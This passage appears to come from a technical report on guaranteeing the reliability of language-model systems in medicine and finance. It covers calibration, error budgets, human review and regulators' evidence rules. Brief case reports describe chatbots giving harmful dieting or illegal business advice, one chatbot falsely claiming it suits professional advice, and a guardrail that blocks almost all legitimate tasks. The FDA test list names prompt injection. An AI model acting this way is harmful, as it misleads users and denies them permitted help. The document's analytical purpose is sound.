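The researchers then calibrated two conformal methods with CheXbert and checked the results against the radiologists' judgments. Each method returns a set of candidate reports meant to include at least one acceptable report 70% of the time. One method came close, at 67% to 68%, with about five reports per set. The other reached 75% to 76% by returning nearly all ten candidates, which leaves the doctor to do most of the selection. The experiment was small and used only one model to generate the reports, but it supports Kontogeorgis and colleagues' advice to check any automatic grader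 against a smaller set of expert judgments.

### When patients, laws or models change

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ systematically from the calibration set. A hospital may start treating sicker patients, a court may overrule a precedent, or a vendor may replace the model. The threshold stays the same, and the system's output doesn't show that the guarantee no longer holds.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller open models. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including enough false claims in the calibration set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. Including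 too few left the share below the target, and builders rarely know in advance how many such claims to expect.

If only the mix of cases changes, weighting can help. The builder estimates how much more common each kind of question has become and weights similar calibration cases accordingly. Noh and colleagues tested this by calibrating on easy medical questions and then asking harder ones. With a 90% target, the share of fully correct answers in the three risk groups fell to between 82% and 88%, and weighting raised it to between 89% and 94%. But in the medium-risk group, weighting also cut the share of claims kept from 55% to 27%. With an 80% target, two of the three groups still fell short after weighting.

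Weighting cannot add a kind of question that is missing from the calibration set or fix labels that have become wrong. After the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey*, for example, calibration answers that presented the undue burden standard as current law were no longer correct, and a lawyer would have to find and regrade them. A new model requires even more work, because it writes different answers and experts have to grade all of them.

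Online recalibration adjusts the threshold during use, making it stricter after errors and looser after a run of correct answers. Kotte found that it reduced violations of the target from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. When the system moved abruptly to a different dataset, it missed the target in 14 of 16 tests, with or without recalibration. These results need some caution because the update rule printed in the paper loosens the threshold after an error instead of tightening it. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used it, the rule could explain some of the failures.

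Recalibration also needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right. A clinic may learn of a wrong dose within hours, but a law firm may wait months for a court to reject an argument. Kotte also tested a monitor that certifies answers only while the accumulated evidence supports the target. It correctly certified none of the 16 abrupt changes, but it too needed a grade for every case. If a guideline or law changes overnight, it is safer to stop answering the affected questions until experts have graded new cases.

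## Working out what the whole system guarantees and keeping it true

Each guarantee described so far covers one part of a system, but a hospital or bank has to decide whether to use the whole system. Its staff can start by listing every way a harmful answer could reach the user. They then write down which layer should stop each one, what that layer guarantees and what the guarantee assumes, and they will find some that no layer is meant to stop.

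### Listing what can go wrong

People who brainstorm such a list tend to leave things out. In a method called STPA, safety engineers take each action a system can perform and ask what happens if the system fails to act, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time, or stops too early or too late. For an insulin assistant that can raise a dose, the dangers would include not raising the dose when glucose stays high, raising it when glucose is low, raising it again before the last increase has taken effect, and continuing to raise it after the patient has improved.

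*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool in which ordinary code creates this list and a language model fills it in. The code makes one slot for every combination of decision-maker, action and question. In each slot the model must either describe a danger or explain why none applies, so it cannot silently skip a question. It can still answer badly, and an expert has to read the result.

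Part of the finished list for an insulin assistant might look like this, with invented limits.

| What could go wrong | Layer | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app gives a dose above the doctor's maximum | Rule layer | Never happens (formal) | Every dose passes through the code, and the stored maximum is right |
| The model extracts a wrong fact | Read-back and range checks | At most 2% of conversations (statistical) | Patients resemble those in the test |
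| The doctor's plan does not cover the case, but the app gives a dose anyway | Lock and referral to the doctor | At most 1% of conversations (statistical) | The mix of cases stays the same |
| The reply misstates the computed dose | Validator | At most 0.5% of conversations (statistical) | The model and its instructions stay the same |
| The doctor's plan is wrong for the patient | None | None | |
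| The patient injects a different dose | None | None | |

The last two rows belong in any claim about the system, because a buyer may otherwise assume the rule layer covers them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) likewise limits its rule engine's guarantee to correct execution of the formal rules.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, calls such a list a "guarantee envelope" and treats everything outside it as something that can at best be measured, not guaranteed. Zhang also warns against mixing guarantees about a single output (the first row) with guarantees about a population (the next three rows).

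### Adding up the error rates

The three statistical limits add up to 3.5% (2% + 1% + 0.5%), so in 100,000 conversations the clinic should expect up to 3,500 with at least one of these errors. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are related (the union bound).

As with extraction errors, the total is lower if errors tend to occur together. With rates exactly at the three limits, the total could be as low as 2%. Independent errors would give 3.47%, so a builder gains almost nothing by assuming independence here. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the same bound to the chance that three layers all work, and notes that measuring how often layers fail together can tighten the bound.

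The rates must all use the same unit, because a limit of 2% per conversation is much stricter than 2% per fact. If each conversation contains five facts and errors are independent, the model can get only about 0.4% of facts wrong and stay within the per-conversation limit.

The chances that the bounds themselves are wrong also add up. The procedure for calculating a 95% bound sets it too low up to 5% of the time. With three such bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 15%, so the clinic can be only 85% confident in the 3.5% total. To be 95% confident in the total, it needs about 98.3% confidence in each bound. Testing the 0.5% limit would then take 817 error-free cases instead of 598.

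As with abstention, the error rate among the answers given can be higher than the rate across all requests. If the 3.5% limit covers all 100,000 conversations and the app refers 30,000 of them to a nurse, all 3,500 allowed errors could be among the other 70,000, a rate of 5%. Zhang's general formula divides the limit by the share of requests that the system answers itself.

When several layers check for the same error in turn, their miss rates multiply. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) gives the calculation for a pipeline in which code checks a model's draft and a second model then reviews it. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the code passes 40% of those, and the second model accepts 30% of the wrong drafts that the code passed, then 1.2% of all drafts (0.10 × 0.40 × 0.30) are wrong and get through.

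The builder has to measure the second model's miss rate on errors that the first check missed, as with any pair of validators. Answers that pass after a retry add a second product of the same kind. The code's factor is zero only for errors that break a rule it soundly checks, so the code isn't guaranteed to catch errors in clinical judgments that nobody has written as rules.

### Human review as the last layer

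A clinic that finds 3,500 errors unacceptable may ask a clinician to read every answer first. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, and at that pace reviewing 100,000 answers would take 7,500 hours.

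A language model's mistakes usually read well, unlike those of speech recognition, which often produces phrases that make no sense. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". The reader has to check the record to catch an error like this. Omissions are even harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Physicians in that study reported missing or confusing information more often than fabrications.

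In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what physicians do with an assistant's wrong answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer and citations from CORA, an assistant that uses retrieval, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

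In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of CORA's citations seemed to support its answer, but abandoned it in 15 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, so the study cannot prove that the citations changed their minds. Still, the results are a reason for caution about systems that rely on users to check citations, especially since these physicians had worked out their own answers first, which a busy reviewer may not do.

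Studies of medical images also found that experts followed wrong advice, though at very different rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists switched from a right to a wrong judgment in only about 7% of AI-supported assessments.

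Much of that difference may come from the denominator. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. By that measure, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study would also look safe, since they switched from right to wrong in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. But when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they gave up the right answer about 35% of the time. A clinic that relies on reviewers to catch errors needs to know the rate for cases where the advice is wrong.

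There is little evidence from everyday practice on whether clinicians catch AI errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI tool to draft 7,545 visit notes, and physicians evaluated 356 of them for errors. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that 18% of those 356 notes had omissions, 11.5% had fabrications, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody corrected it. Physicians edited a median of 9% of the text, but that figure does not show whether they edited the parts that contained errors. *From authoring to editing* notes that studies of these tools measure time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors. Some financial regulators also have doubts about human review.

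A clinic can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in some of the drafts they read and blocking those drafts from reaching patients. If reviewers caught 65% of errors, 1,225 of the 3,500 would remain. The planted errors should include omissions and mistakes with plausible citations, or the catch rate will look too high.

### What can break the claim after launch

The claim describes the system on the day of the test. Each of these later changes breaks an assumption behind it.

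| Change | Broken assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | The model in use is the one that was tested | Pin the version and run regression tests before switching |
| A law or guideline changes | The rules are current | Give every rule an owner and an expiry date |
| New kinds of user arrive | Users resemble the test cases | Have experts review a sample from each group |
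| Conversations drift out of scope | The rules cover the questions people ask | Review a sample of topics and refuse those outside the scope |
| Staff override the rules | The rules decide the case | Log every override and review the reasons |
| Programmers add a feature | Every answer passes through the checks | Test every route to the user and redo the list of dangers |

Pinning means using one fixed version of a model instead of whatever the vendor currently serves under the same name. Zhang cites evidence that models change behaviour while keeping the same name, and notes that few systems record which version produced each output. Vendors eventually withdraw old versions, so pinning only gives the clinic time to test the replacement.

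A regression test runs the new version on a fixed set of cases with known right answers. Staff should check each case as well as the total, because a version that fixes twenty old errors but makes ten new ones will still get a better score. Passing the test does not renew the statistical bound, because that requires newly graded cases. Staff should also rerun the tests after changes to the instructions, the search program or the dosing rules. UpDoc's change plan with the FDA requires all software tests to pass.

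Rules need owners because nobody else may notice when they go out of date. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested models on 28 guidelines that one cancer collection, Onkopedia, had updated in 2025 alone. If a rule has an expiry date, it stops working unless its owner confirms it, so when the owner forgets, the system refuses to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Zhang recommends that the system also record everything that each saved answer or calibrated threshold depends on, and mark it as possibly out of date when any of those things changes.

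Conversations can also change while the software stays the same. Zhang cites a study in which models' performance fell by an average of 39% when users gave their instructions over several messages instead of one. A bank that tested its assistant only on single questions would have no valid bound for customers who explain their situation bit by bit. When a member of staff overrides the rule layer, its guarantee no longer applies to that case. Frequent overrides may mean that staff are careless or that the rule is wrong, and someone has to read the cases to find out.

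The clinic should set a stop condition for sampled review before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. Suppose experts review 100 randomly chosen conversations a week, and the clinic suspends the app if they find eight or more errors. At the permitted error rate of 3.5%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 2.4% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 10%, the chance of suspension in any given week would be 79%. Some events should suspend the app immediately, such as the release of a single dose above the doctor's maximum, which would prove that an assumption behind the formal guarantee is false.

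### Tessa and the feature that wrote its own replies

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. In May 2023 it suggested that Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and lose 1 to 2 pounds a week. NEDA took Tessa offline within a day of receiving her screenshots.

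The version of Tessa that researchers built and tested could use only a limited number of prewritten replies, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told the association about it, and NEDA told Cheddar News that the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming" (*How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*).

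The assumption that every reply came from the approved script failed. A program could have enforced it exactly by checking each outgoing message against the list of approved replies and blocking any that didn't match.

That check would not have made every reply suitable. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" That sentence could pass any review of the script and still be wrong for that user. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* also casts doubt on whether Tessa was ever truly rule-based, because a description of it mentioned a "proprietary AI algorithm". In October 2022 another professional had complained that Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks. Cass said that text was prewritten, but a leader of the research team denied that her team had written it. A dated record of each approved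 script would have settled the dispute.

### Air Canada's chatbot and the page it linked to

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's policy page, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt booked and applied in time but did not get the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

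The tribunal recorded that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. Many people cite this case as a warning about language models, but a hand-written script that nobody had updated could have given the same reply. Either way, the assumption that the chatbot's answers matched the policy page was false. Someone responsible for the policy could have asked the chatbot the same questions after every change and compared its answers with the page.

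The link did not protect Air Canada either. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal said customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

### New York City's chatbot and its 95% accuracy

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that used generative AI from Microsoft. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the chatbot told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both illegal in the city. The city had assumed that a model with access to official pages would give answers that agreed with those pages.

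According to the Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. The city added a warning not to use it for legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's scope from business to government services generally. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it was still unreliable. When auditors asked about business waste disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they repeated the question word for word, it gave a detailed answer. The city's monitoring report for that August had recorded no inconsistent answers.

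The city's technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The office had divided by the number of prompts it recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. When the auditors divided by the number of questions, they got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025, and even those figures left out answers that the office had classed as having "room for improvement".

The office also put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, but this figure treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 (71%) were dissatisfied. This is not a fair estimate for all users, since people with a complaint are probably more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure can replace having experts grade a random sample of answers.

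The office rejected the auditors' recommendation to test the chatbot systematically for flaws, saying it already did so. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and identified it as a possible way to save money, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February. That was almost two years after the first reports of illegal advice.

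## What health regulators accept as evidence

Medical software may need a regulator's authorisation before anyone can sell it. The regulator decides which tests count as evidence and whether to accept a proof about one part of the product.

### When software is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The FDA does not usually regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A program that calculates insulin doses is therefore a device whether it uses a language model or fixed code.

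Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes an exception for some software that supports clinicians. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
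- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA updated its guidance on this exception in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports the professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can check the reasoning.

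A rule layer makes the last condition easier to meet. Suppose a model extracts a patient's weight and kidney function from a clinic note, and fixed code looks up the dose in the hospital's table. The screen can show the weight, the kidney function, the table row and the dose, and a doctor can check them in seconds. A language model that recommends a dose directly can also write an explanation, but that explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at the dose.

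The basis also includes the extraction of facts from the text. If the screen shows a weight of 40 kilograms without the sentence it came from, the doctor can check the calculation but not the weight. A builder who hopes to qualify should therefore show the source of every fact.

This exception does not cover software that advises patients. UpDoc tells patients how much insulin to take, so it needed FDA review even though its dosing code is fixed.

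### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance, even in draft. According to the agency's web page, the paper changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Formal policy could be years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which notes that key guidance on AI devices came years after a similar paper in 2019.

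The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices sorts software functions by risk along two axes, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail. The first axis is how independently the function acts, from giving general information, such as a heart-risk score, to giving advice that directs an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting without supervision. The second is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

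Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. When the software acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. Functions for patients may rank higher than functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to notice a mistake.

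It is unclear how far a rule layer would move a product on this grid. A dose cap makes some wrong outputs impossible, which could reduce the worst harm. But a dose within the cap can still be dangerous for a particular patient, and the advice is just as directive as before. Limbic's product Unpacked puts a safety layer around a general language model. In a separate article, the consultancy Innolitics places Unpacked towards the "limited" end of the harm axis because of its restrictions on use and its clinician oversight, but the FDA may not agree. Covington points out that the paper does not connect the grid to the three existing medical device classes or specify how much evidence each region would require.

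### Ten things to test

The FDA compares its approach to how medicine assesses doctors, who pass examinations and supervised practice without facing every case they might meet. Makers would first run a large set of tests outside the clinic on the final product, including its instructions and guardrails, rather than on the underlying model alone. The paper lists ten elements, and which ones are used for a device would depend on its purpose and risk.

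| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How soon the system escalates, and whether it does so too rarely or too often |
| Staying within scope | Prompt injection, emotional manipulation and drift in long conversations; refusing too much also counts as failure |
| Uncertainty | Whether it sounds confident about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
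| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Quantities | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user and the user's tendency to over-trust it |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, and changes in the order of the information |
| Subgroups | Differences by population, dialect, accent and literacy |
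| Agent behaviour | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, and human approval before irreversible actions |

Fixed code could handle most tasks involving quantities, since it converts units and computes doses the same way every time. It can also enforce the human approval that the last element calls for. It helps much less with communication, or with understanding a patient who has an unfamiliar accent.

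The rule about refusals matters to vendors who promote a guardrail only by its block rate. LeanGuard's test policy for medical agents stopped most direct attacks but also almost all legitimate tasks, so it would presumably fail this rule.

The FDA is still considering whether independent organisations could run the tests or maintain the test cases. Shared tests would make products easier to compare, but Innolitics reports that the paper also lists weaknesses of public benchmarks: models may have seen the questions during training, scores may cluster near the top, and the cases may not resemble real patients.

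### Confirming the results with patients

High scores might not carry over to a clinic, so the FDA would also want what it calls clinical confirmation. The paper describes five forms, in increasing order of rigour:

1. The maker runs the system on inputs from past patients.
2. The system runs in a live clinic, but staff do not see its outputs (shadow deployment).
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge its outputs on real cases.
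5. The maker runs a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

According to the paper, not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, a device could be judged against the consensus of a clinician panel or the performance of a median clinician. The FDA also asks how many cases such tests need. Tests for rare errors can require thousands.

Shadow deployment seems especially useful when a language model extracts the facts that a rule layer acts on. Staff could check each extracted fact against the patient's record and count the errors that would have changed a dose, without exposing anyone to them. A retrospective test on tidy records might miss errors caused by bad phone lines and half-finished sentences.

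The FDA writes that judges would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, even when the judge is a language model. Innolitics reads this as permission to use such judges, and recommends checking them against a sample that people have graded. Kontogeorgis and colleagues' X-ray study showed that this check is essential. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025), a paper with FDA involvement, describes three approaches to evaluation. These are benchmarks, human evaluation and model-based evaluation, and each has disadvantages.

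### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours relying less on studies before launch and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch covers one version and one test population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics proposed this approach to the FDA in 2024 and sells help with submissions, so it has a stake in the outcome. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has floated the idea before but has been reluctant to use it. The agency is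 trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which collects real-world data on devices while waiving the requirement for authorisation before sale, according to MedTech Dive.

Monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients, and only if someone checks carefully, as the audit of New York City's chatbot showed. A sound rule layer could make it safer to rely on monitoring, because limits such as a dose cap would prevent some of the worst outcomes from the first day, while error rates are still uncertain.

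Guardrails can change after launch. Arnold & Porter lists them, along with models, prompts and retrieval methods, among the components whose updates can alter a device. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds the logic that coordinates these components. Depending on the change, the maker might only have to document it, or might need FDA approval first. A plan agreed in advance, like UpDoc's, could cover some updates.

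Changes by the model's vendor are harder to control because the device maker may not know about them. The FDA suggests a voluntary file in which a vendor would confidentially describe its model, its guardrails and its commitments to announce updates. Device makers could cite the file in their submissions, but they would still have to show that the finished device is safe. The paper concedes that vendors have little incentive to disclose so much.

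### Whether a proof about one component would count

None of the ten elements calls for a formal proof, and the FDA wants to evaluate the whole product. A proof that the dose never exceeds the doctor's maximum would therefore probably count as supporting evidence, for instance in the maker's risk analysis, but it could not replace the other tests.

A proof about the dosing code would still be worth submitting, because it covers every possible input, which no set of test cases can do. Testing every conceivable input may be unreasonable, according to the paper described in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The part of the system that turns a patient's words into numbers is open-ended and still needs testing.

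A rule layer may also affect whether the FDA regards a device as generative. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the agency defined such a device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". A maker could argue that a language model is not integral if it only converses and fixed code computes the dose. The argument is weaker if conversation is the only way to report a glucose reading.

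The same document warns that the FDA may struggle to assign a risk class when a device has no clear limits on its use. Fixed rules help by setting those limits. According to a summary by the Norwegian Directorate of Health, the FDA also advises makers to consider whether generative AI would put a device in a higher risk class than a non-generative version. UpDoc's maker compared the app with an older dose calculator and submitted no clinical tests. This is only one clearance, but it suggests that keeping the decision in fixed code can reduce the evidence the FDA demands, even though the product is still regulated as a device.

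### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Some of the disagreement is about how much credit regulators should give a safeguard.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that safeguards alone should not determine whether software is a medical device. If software is a device, the Chamber wants the required evidence to reflect its safeguards and how its output leads to clinical action, including any review by a qualified person. On this view, a tool that suggests a topic for a patient's next appointment carries much less risk than one that recommends changing medication immediately.

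The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples for the two axes, because otherwise makers may describe similar devices differently and reviewers may lack a common standard. It warns that sharp jumps in requirements between parts of the grid could lead makers to design products around the category boundaries instead of the actual risk. For example, a vendor could add a rule layer that rarely affects a decision and present the product as rule-based. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who would benefit from lighter requirements, but this warning would apply to them too.

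In a letter written before the discussion paper, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an industry group, warned against forcing generative AI into "static, deterministic molds" that would hinder improvements and quick safety updates. This concern is reasonable for a system that discusses any symptom a patient raises, because nobody can write all of its advice as rules. It is less convincing for dosing, because UpDoc's change plan allows updates to other parts of the system while the dosing logic stays fixed.

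Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want liability for the devices' safety and performance to fall on developers, not doctors. That would make it harder for a vendor to offer "a clinician reviews everything" as its main safeguard.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Some states are experimenting while the FDA consults. In January 2026 Utah announced a 12-month agreement that lets Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. Under this arrangement, known as a regulatory sandbox, Utah relaxed some of its own rules in return for oversight, but it cannot waive federal device law.

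Much of the agreement consists of limits that code can enforce. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. Patients whose requests the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics (2026).

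These rules leave the AI to judge whether a permitted renewal is still suitable, for instance when a patient mentions a new symptom. Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The company measured that rate itself, and matching a treatment plan is a different task from deciding whether a renewal is safe.

The agreement has three phases, and physicians review the output for the first 250 patients. If they found no errors in 250 renewals, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%. But 250 patients spread over 192 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug, so the physicians could easily miss a problem with a particular drug.

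*Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, describes the programme as allowing renewals without a clinician's involvement at the time of renewal. But when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status update about three months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The system and the clinicians had disagreed in some cases, and Doctronic's analysis rated the risk in these as minor to moderate.

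An outside team that attacked the system to test it found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely, and noted that "hard stops" prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The update is therefore mildly reassuring about AI with a clinician approving each renewal, but it has no results for AI acting alone. The agreement expires in early 2027 unless Utah extends it.

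In Utah, fixed limits helped define what the state would permit, but they did not replace human review. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let AI developers get waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

### The European Union

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the decision it informs and the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The rule does not mention the technology, so fixed code and a language model that advise on the same insulin dose belong in the same class.

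An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa and above. A rule layer can help with the evidence, because the Regulation requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, and fixed code always computes the same dose from the same facts. The maker still needs clinical evidence for the whole product.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties, which depend more on the product's design. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a simple dose calculator is not an AI system, but a language model added to it is. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. A component counts as a safety component if its failure endangers someone's health. A model that can record a glucose reading of 62 as 162 seems to meet that definition,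 even if it never chooses a dose.

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. It does not require formal proofs, though a proof could help show that a system is robust.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The original text set 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A month later it proposed that the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. Makers should therefore check the current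 consolidated text for their deadlines.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, also starts from a product's intended purpose. In 2023 it said that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that one developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is.

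Great Britain's rules derive from older EU directives, which place much stand-alone software in class I, where makers declare compliance themselves. The government plans to move more software into higher classes. Having fixed code make the decision does not lower a product's class under either the current rules or the plan. The maker can include the code's tests or proofs in its technical file, but must show that the complete product is safe and performs as intended.

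Since June 2025 makers have also had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. The MHRA runs a sandbox of its own, the AI Airlock, where it works with companies on how to gather evidence for AI products. Unlike Utah's agreement, taking part does not authorise a company to put its product on the market.

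## What bank and securities regulators accept as evidence

Banks and brokers can usually start using new software without a regulator's approval. Examiners later ask how the firm knows that the software works, and the firm is responsible for any decision or message that breaks the law. It therefore has to decide for itself what evidence to collect.

### Model risk management and the change of April 2026

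Model risk management is how banks check the calculations they rely on, such as estimates of how many borrowers will default. Before a model is used, reviewers test whether its design and assumptions make sense. Later, they compare its estimates with what happened and watch for signs that the model is getting worse. Regulators look for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and authority to get a model changed.

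US guidance issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, shaped model risk management for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

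SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that turns input data into "quantitative estimates" by applying statistical, economic or financial theories. The 2011 definition did not require a model to be complex. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic. It also excludes "deterministic rule-based processes and software" if no statistical, economic or financial theories underpin "their design or use". A footnote leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

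When a language model reads loan applications and fixed code decides them, the guidance often won't cover either the model or the code. But the condition about theories matters, as some parts of a lending system show.

| Part of the system | Covered by SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads payslips | No | It is generative AI |
| Fixed cap of $50,000 per loan | No | It is a rule with no theory behind it |
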